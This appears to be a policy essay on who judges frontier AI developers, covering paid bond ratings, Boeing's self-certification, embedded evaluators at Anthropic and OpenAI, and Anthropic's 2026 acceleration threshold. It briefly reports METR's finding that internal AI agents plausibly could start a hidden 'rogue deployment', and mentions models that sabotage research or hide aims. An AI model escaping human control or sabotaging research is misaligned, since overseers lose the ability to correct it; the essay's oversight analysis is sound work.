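Bond ratings provide better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors originally paid for their opinions. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came from bonds where the agency had the most reason to please the issuer, such as those expected to bring in larger fees.

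Higher ratings aren't necessarily less informative. Samuel Bonsall, who studied the same switch in 2014, found that ratings became more informative about companies' future profits after issuers began to pay. Companies may share more with an agency they have hired. A developer may likewise show more to evaluators it has chosen, so letting the developer choose can give a judge more access but less independence.

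Adding judges helps only if someone other than the party being judged pays them. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that when Fitch, a third rating agency paid by issuers, gained market share, its two older rivals gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. By contrast, Han Xia found in 2014 that the quality of Standard & Poor's ratings of a company improved after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover that company. Four evaluators may therefore be no more candid about a developer than one would be, if all four hope the developer will hire them again.

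Investors lose money when a bond's credit rating is wrong, so some of them will pay for accuracy. The people endangered by a destabilizing lead have no similar market for accurate assessments of it. Anthropic's shareholders would pay to know the size of its lead, but they profit from that lead. Bond investors can also eventually see whether the rating agency was right, because the bond either defaults or doesn't.

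### When the judge is on the payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliner designs. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees make findings on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and fewer than 50 FAA officials oversaw them.

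In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had told the FAA in its safety assessment that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers learned of the change only after the first crash. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

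The system had worked tolerably for decades, and its main justification, that the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, applies even more strongly to unreleased AI models. But the FAA had a legal standard for safety and could refuse certification or ground the aircraft. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, but no agency like the FAA oversees him.

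### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a team of these evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) sets criteria for independence that rule out equity in the developer and financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is far too large to need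 Anthropic's fees, but it has an interest in customers trusting Anthropic's models. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

METR has much better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic Risk Report, still needs approval to publish.

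METR's access has grown quickly. Its evidence for reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For its November study of Anthropic's acceleration, which was separate from the embedded work, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff.

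The developers did not offer such terms at once. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it left methods and conclusions to the evaluators it already knew. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Under either account, each developer was negotiating with the people who would evaluate it and could have chosen others.

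OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will test OpenAI's monitoring and look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

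*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. The nonprofit will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, and it accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases.

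A ban on publishing results about internal models would defeat an outside assessment of a destabilizing lead, because the models that put a developer dangerously far ahead may be the ones it hasn't released. For most other safety questions, such a ban is only an inconvenience.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo considers the right to explain publicly what limited its work essential to the deal (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names, according to UA.News (*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted by Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.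 METR relied partly on interviews to explain Anthropic's acceleration, but under this rule an engineer's remark that AI now does most of her research might never appear in a report.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the four assessments covers how fast OpenAI is progressing or how far ahead it is.

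### Working without a fee

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that studies frontier models can replace a lost fee with donations, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

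When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, The Indian Express reported. This influence did not require a threat from OpenAI, and funding METR from a different source would not have prevented it.

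SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and is socially too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

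The objection about staff is hard to dismiss. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of METR's six evaluators. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that the company also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator. Boeing had around 30 representatives for each FAA official. Evaluators who study one question need far fewer people than a regulator who must approve every part of an aircraft, but six people can't watch the whole company.

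SE Gyges probably asks for more independence from social ties than anyone can supply at present. Most people who know how frontier models work have worked at AI companies or alongside people who do, and a rule that excluded them all would leave judges who couldn't tell good evidence from bad. METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including that Anthropic's August Risk Report understated the company's acceleration. A narrower rule could exclude assessors who hold shares in the developer, live with its employees or are negotiating for a job there. It could also cover whole organisations, since a developer may want to buy one. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

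Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do not need donations or fees. But like METR, they test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, so they have the same problem with access.

### Measuring a lead takes more than one company

Even a judge with perfect access to Anthropic could not measure its lead without data from its closest rival, and the judge would have to look at several rivals to tell which is closest.

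The data must also be comparable. Suppose a judge gives the same tests to the best internal models of two developers, A and B. A's model scores 170 and B's scores 163, a score A passed five months ago. By that measure, B is five months behind. But B is gaining 2 points a month and at that rate would reach 170 in three and a half months. The second figure is more relevant to Anthropic's lead-conditional clause, which depends on whether a competitor will "soon" have such a model. To estimate that time, the judge would need to know about B's computing power and planned training runs, which are among the things B least wants to reveal.

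Companies could publish more of this themselves. In September, Anthropic urged other developers to report how much of their research AI carries out, with a public method that might allow comparisons between companies. OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. These figures would help outsiders, but each company would still be assessing itself.

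In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power and the share of its research budget spent on capital. They suggest that governments collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that companies show especially sensitive figures only to a select group, such as auditors.

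Combined figures can show that the industry is speeding up, but they hide one developer's lead. If four developers each gain 20 points in a year, the average gain is 20. The average is also 20 if one gains 50 and the other three gain 10 each, so somebody has to see the separate figures to detect the lead.

### One judge for several rivals

METR has come closest to this role. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control, and concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running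 without people's knowledge.

The project shows that four fierce competitors will give one outsider confidential information at the same time, at least on a question where none of them expects to come out the winner. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, mentions that each company got its own private report. METR wrote in the public report that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

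A study of leads would be harder to run on the terms METR used. Any company could have left silently at any stage, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part, according to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). This probably made it easier for companies to join. But in a study of who is ahead, the company with a dangerous lead would have the best reason to leave, and readers would see a close race among those that stayed. xAI was not among the four companies, so the study would have omitted it even if all four had cooperated fully.

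A judge shared by several companies might also carry secrets from one to another. An evaluator who has seen a successful training method at Anthropic can't forget it when evaluating OpenAI, and a careless question might give it away. Secrets held by the judge could also be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, including one failed attempt to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a reliable private estimate of its lead would also be worth a great deal to an investor.

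To reduce the risk of leaks, developers have discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent any embedded evaluator from measuring a lead. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the developers have evidently not applied it that strictly.

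A judge could instead keep a separate team at each company. The teams would run the same tests and pass only the scores, the dates and a forecast of the next model to a small central group. That group would never see how any company trained its models. Model architecture could stay off limits, as it already is for METR at Anthropic.

The central group would also need to be careful about what it published. With only two companies, an average reveals the rival's score. A developer that scored 170 and reads that the average is 165 knows that its rival scored 160. With four companies, it learns only the average of the other three. Publishing an exact gap could also make the race more dangerous, as better information did in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The judge could instead publish a range, such as a lead of three to six months, and give more detail only to the leader's board and to governments.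 Even this would give Anthropic's executives far better evidence than they have now for deciding whether their lead-conditional clause applies.

### How the present arrangements score

The table shows whether current arrangements meet the six conditions, and includes the new system in the Gujarat trial for comparison. The evidence column shows whether the judge can see enough to assess a lead.

| Arrangement | Others appoint | Others pay | Sees enough evidence | Free to publish | Finding binds | Returns uninvited |
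|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes | Acceleration only | Mostly | No | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No | No | No | Limited | No | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Government institutes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Gujarat trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pollution | To the regulator | Regulator could act | Yes |

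Developers have made the most progress on payment and publication, which they can improve without giving up control over which evaluators they let in. They could fix the first and last columns without waiting for a law. Several developers could pay into a common fund whose managers appoint evaluators for two-year terms. The managers could choose by lottery, though this would be crude with only four or five qualified teams, and they would have to exclude any team with a conflict of interest. But even with only two candidates, taking the choice away from the developer would remove most of its power to reward a lenient evaluator. The fund could also pay for new teams, and would probably have to, since the present ones already work for several companies.

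The finding should become binding only after these changes. Boeing's representatives made findings with legal force while Boeing employed them, which gave the company's own opinion the authority of the state. If an evaluator can only publish, readers can discount its report if they think the evaluator is too close to the developer.

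## Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic but cannot make the company act on them. It examined Anthropic's claims about automated research three times in 2026. METR published its latest findings in November, and within five days Anthropic told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. In its May review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.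 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because newer evidence, including its own tests, showed that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields. Nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields, either. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This proved the most important criticism, because Anthropic declared acceleration in November. Staff who are asked only whether a model can replace a researcher could keep answering "no" while the company's research pace doubled.

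The criticism seems to have had some effect, although it was not binding. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Neither review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that selected organisations had been using since April.

### The estimates from July to October

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

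Suppose, for example, that research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then yields about 2.8 times as much research. If half of the new code were padding, research would only double. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had.

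Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Kwa could also be right, because he was estimating researchers' output rather than the pace of progress.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once a model gets nearly full marks, the test can't measure how much better the next model is, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and judgement.

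The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of this report, Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed both the public version and a private one. In November, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

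The miscounted answer in February and the understatement in August probably both made the risk look smaller, as self-serving bias would. But honest staff with data a few months old could also underestimate a fast-changing pace, and two errors are too few to show a pattern.

Anthropic's speed-up estimates rose during the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. This estimate did not rule out a doubling, but Anthropic did not claim the sustained doubling that its policy required. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company gave a figure of 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

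### What Anthropic first told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration document on 1 June, filed it publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. In an amended version, probably that of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. It said it had not found that any of its current models exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

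Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. This is consistent with METR's verdict on the August report. The company told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control.

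Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met once the company expects the required pace, even if it has not yet observed it. That made "may imminently meet" an awkward phrase for Anthropic to use. The distinction between "may imminently meet" and "expects to meet" is technically defensible, but it depends on how likely Anthropic thought a doubling was, which outsiders could not know.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

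METR's staff studied Anthropic's acceleration from 12 August to 29 October. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Zvi quotes METR's list of the evidence it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which avoided particularly sensitive topics. It had help throughout from the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

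METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of progress before and after October 2025. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR estimated the later pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that different choices of method moved the estimate further. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

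The result depends on models that the public has never seen. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it calculated that its strongest models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, but Opus 4.7 was only one point above. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had not changed.

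METR was able to add three unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. With these models included, METR saw a sustained acceleration, and its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card.

METR found the cause of the acceleration harder to establish than its pace. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that the use of AI explained about 80% of the current acceleration, though this was very uncertain and other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported, partly because it came from informal Slack polls that they had answered with little effort.

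Researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. It could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret this. Most of those on the project came to think the pace had roughly doubled, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They found a clear acceleration surprising because research usually gets harder as a field advances and progress depends on ever more computing power. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team's surprise makes the finding more credible, because an organisation that studies AI risk might be suspected of wanting an alarming result.

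### Whether 1.9 is enough

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. But METR's central estimate was less than a doubling. The table compares METR's evidence with the four conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Condition | METR's evidence | Whether it holds |
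|---|---|---|
| The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without AI | 1.9 times the old pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI | Not on the central estimate, but plausible as a forecast |
| The pace is double the fastest earlier pace | 1.9 times the old pace, which may have been unusually slow | Uncertain |
| Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | About 80% of the acceleration | Yes |
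| The trend is likely to bring more acceleration | No significant bottlenecks found for the next 12 months | Probably, though METR is not confident |

The figure of 1.9 understates how far Anthropic was from the first condition. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points, it contributes 7.2, and Anthropic would gain 11.8 points a year without it. The current pace is then 1.6 times the pace without AI. To reach twice the pace without AI, Anthropic would have to gain 23.6 points a year, which is within METR's confidence interval but well above its central estimate.

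The second condition has a similar problem because METR compared the current pace with an earlier period, while the policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier progress over at least three model generations. If the company once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, 19 points a year is again only about 1.6 times as fast.

Cotra's reading therefore depends largely on what Anthropic could expect, since the policy allows a forecast. METR had seen signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and warned that its estimate might be too low if AI took over more research tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast extrapolates far from a short trend, but slower progress than he predicts would be enough to raise 1.9 to 2.4.

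In early November, a careful assessor could have defended either a "met" or a "not met" verdict on the threshold. The decision depended on a forecast, and the people best placed to make that forecast worked at Anthropic.

### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything removed. The conclusions did depend on removed material, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

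METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It conceded that readers of the public version could not assess the evidence themselves and would have to trust METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since a developer that explained how it had doubled its pace might help others do the same. But methods that are dangerous to share are usually also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell why a particular detail was redacted.

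KSL notes that McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. His position is close to that of the imagined safety officer with stock options, though as a founder he also shares control of the company. To his credit, he said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Zvi regrets the removal of METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The removal matters especially for the threshold, because Anthropic would have less reason to expect further acceleration if a shortage of data or computing power were about to slow it down. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, but readers have only its final view and can't follow the reasoning.

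Zvi thinks METR was implying that the evidence it could not publish made a stronger case. That is possible, but METR also said, in uncutnews.ch's translation, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might have made the finding look less certain. Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published without them.

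### From "may imminently meet" to "has met"

On 9 November, four days after METR published its findings, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. The next day it amended its registration document and offered its shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

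By then, Anthropic had also changed the wording of its statement about the threshold to "has met". Techkoll attributes this wording to CASRAI, a research administration organisation, so its account of the filing is second-hand. Techkoll also cites a *Financial Times* report from the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This supports the substance of CASRAI's account.

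A registration document is an odd place for such a declaration, because its main readers are investors and their lawyers. The declaration is one sentence in a list of risks, without the baseline, forecast or models behind it. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Outsiders need that analysis to see how the company concluded from an estimate just short of double that it "has met" the threshold.

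The Future of Life Institute published its statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the listing. The signatories included Tegmark, the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. They wanted limits on Anthropic's political influence, and Tegmark asked prospective investors to consider whether the returns were worth risking the lives of people they loved. These critics objected to the acceleration itself, so Anthropic's admission of it did not make its conduct more acceptable to them.

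### What the declaration required and what Anthropic did

Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to the logging, security research and model checks listed in its policy, but not to a pause. It also committed Anthropic to getting an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that went further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the main ones:

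- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Safety work is exempt.
- It moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment, which concerns whether a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions.
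- It began setting up new computing systems to protect its models' weights from theft.

Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WPXI reports that he promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Research inside the company can continue during both the release pause and the training delay. Only the 14-day wait directly interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next, and it probably slows research only slightly. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training about a month or six weeks apart. If Anthropic finished a new model every six weeks, and each made research 10% faster than the last, the wait would leave researchers using the older model for a third of each cycle. They would work about 9% slower during that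 time than with the new model, which is about 3% slower over the whole cycle.

The wait is more useful for finding faults. If a new model sabotages research or has hidden aims, Anthropic has two weeks to notice before the model can influence its successor. The exemption for safety work is sensible because a stronger model may be better at finding such faults. But some work improves both safety and capabilities, such as research on making models follow instructions more reliably, and Anthropic decides whether it is exempt. Amodei proposed a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for federal law.

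### Three explanations

Anthropic may have made an honest declaration under outside pressure, its lawyers may have wanted to protect the company before the listing, or it may have made a gesture that required little of it. More than one of these could be true, and they don't all explain the same events.

Anthropic changed its position soon after METR published and accepted findings it did not like, as we would expect if outside pressure led to an honest declaration. It had also invited METR months earlier, and with a central estimate of 1.9 it could have kept arguing for a while that the threshold was not met.

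The dates, though, make it unlikely that Anthropic learned something decisive from METR on 5 November. METR finished its investigation on 29 October, and Anthropic had to read the full report to redact it. If the amendment of 2 November included the words "may imminently meet", Anthropic probably knew roughly what METR had found by then. The main change between 2 and 10 November was that METR's findings became public. Pressure from METR's publication therefore explains the new wording better than a sudden discovery inside Anthropic.

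Legal caution also fits the timing well. After METR published and Cotra said that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, shareholders who later lost money could have called the phrase "may imminently meet" misleading. Declaring too early that the threshold had been met was less risky, because the declaration did not require a pause. According to National Law Review, staff of the US securities regulator may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks before it lists, and companies often revise their documents in response. But some changes reflect new developments or management's own choices, and there is no direct evidence that the regulator asked for this one.

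Legal caution doesn't explain why Anthropic postponed training on 30 November. Its shares had been trading for 11 days, and a company does not need to postpone training to make a risk disclosure accurate. The delay also went against what Anthropic had told investors in October. Zvi understood the original filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

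If the measures were a token gesture, we would expect Anthropic to choose restrictions that were easy to accept and left its main plans unchanged. The 14-day wait fits this, as does the timing of the pause on general releases, which came only three weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. The delay may also not have been entirely new, if it was the one the company had already disclosed in October.

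Nathan Calvin's list of ways Anthropic behaves like any other company in a race also supports this explanation. The list, which Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes a team designing the company's own chips, huge computing deals and heavy spending on accelerating research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary. They may be, but they affect Anthropic's long-term pace far more than a six-week delay does. Observer reports that the company's 10 November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

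The release pause is the best evidence against this explanation, because it becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. Anthropic stopped offering new models to the general public just after OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Anthropic most likely changed the wording to "has met" out of legal caution, prompted by METR's published findings. Even if so, METR's work mattered, because an evaluator with no power over the company had made it risky to keep the old wording. The November measures are harder to explain, but the table shows how later events could help.

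| Later event | Honest restraint | Legal caution | Cheap gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work is unfinished in January | Anthropic extends the delay | No clear prediction | Training starts anyway |
| A rival releases a much better model | The release pause continues until safeguards improve | No clear prediction | The release pause ends |
| Anthropic's pace falls below the threshold | It publishes the figures and explains the change | It revises its legal disclosures | The restrictions end without much explanation |
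| Declaring a new danger would be expensive | Anthropic declares it | It discloses what the law requires | It finds a reason not to declare it |

Outsiders would find some of these events hard to interpret. Training could start in January because Anthropic had finished the safety work or because it had lost patience, and the company decides when it is satisfied. METR's evaluators could help if they were free to report which safety work was unfinished.

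### Acceleration without a declared lead

In November, Anthropic declared that its progress had accelerated. It did not declare that it was dangerously far ahead of its rivals, and its recent results would not have made such a lead obvious. Zvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when many people disliked its recent Opus models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's unreleased models may have put it well ahead by October, but METR had not compared them with OpenAI's or Google's best internal models.

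After the declaration, whether Anthropic's lead-conditional clause applied depended mainly on its competitors. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between companies suggests he did not think competitors were far enough behind for the clause to apply. Anthropic chose the six-week delay itself, so it can end the delay whenever it is satisfied with its progress on safety, without disclosing how large it believes its lead is.

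## Public authorities as the judge

No public authority has a say in when Anthropic ends its training delay. To make that decision in a developer's place, an authority would need the power to stop work on a model before the developer declared a danger. That power would also have to cover models the developer uses only internally, since these may account for most of a destabilizing lead.

Until recently, governments had no way to follow which models companies used in their own research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the British and American institutes tested models only before release. It suggested that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

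### What the rules of December 2026 can stop

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

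The developer does not control the trigger here, but the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market and largely exempts those it uses only for its own research. The Commission could therefore take Claude off sale in Paris while Anthropic kept using a stronger, unreleased model in San Francisco. The fine might also be too small to change that. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion would be about $2 billion, whereas the imaginary developer with a $200 billion lead lost $60 billion by pausing.

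California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, but the state's attorney general can only seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A company can quietly get far ahead of its competitors without causing such an incident. California has also legislated on AI auditors, which may improve outside checks but does not give the state power to halt training.

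New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops this ban and largely follows California's law, with somewhat higher penalties. In both states, the developer writes the framework it must obey, so it also chooses the threshold.

Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. An audit could embarrass a developer, but AI changes a lot in a year. A developer that finished a new model every six weeks would finish eight between audits.

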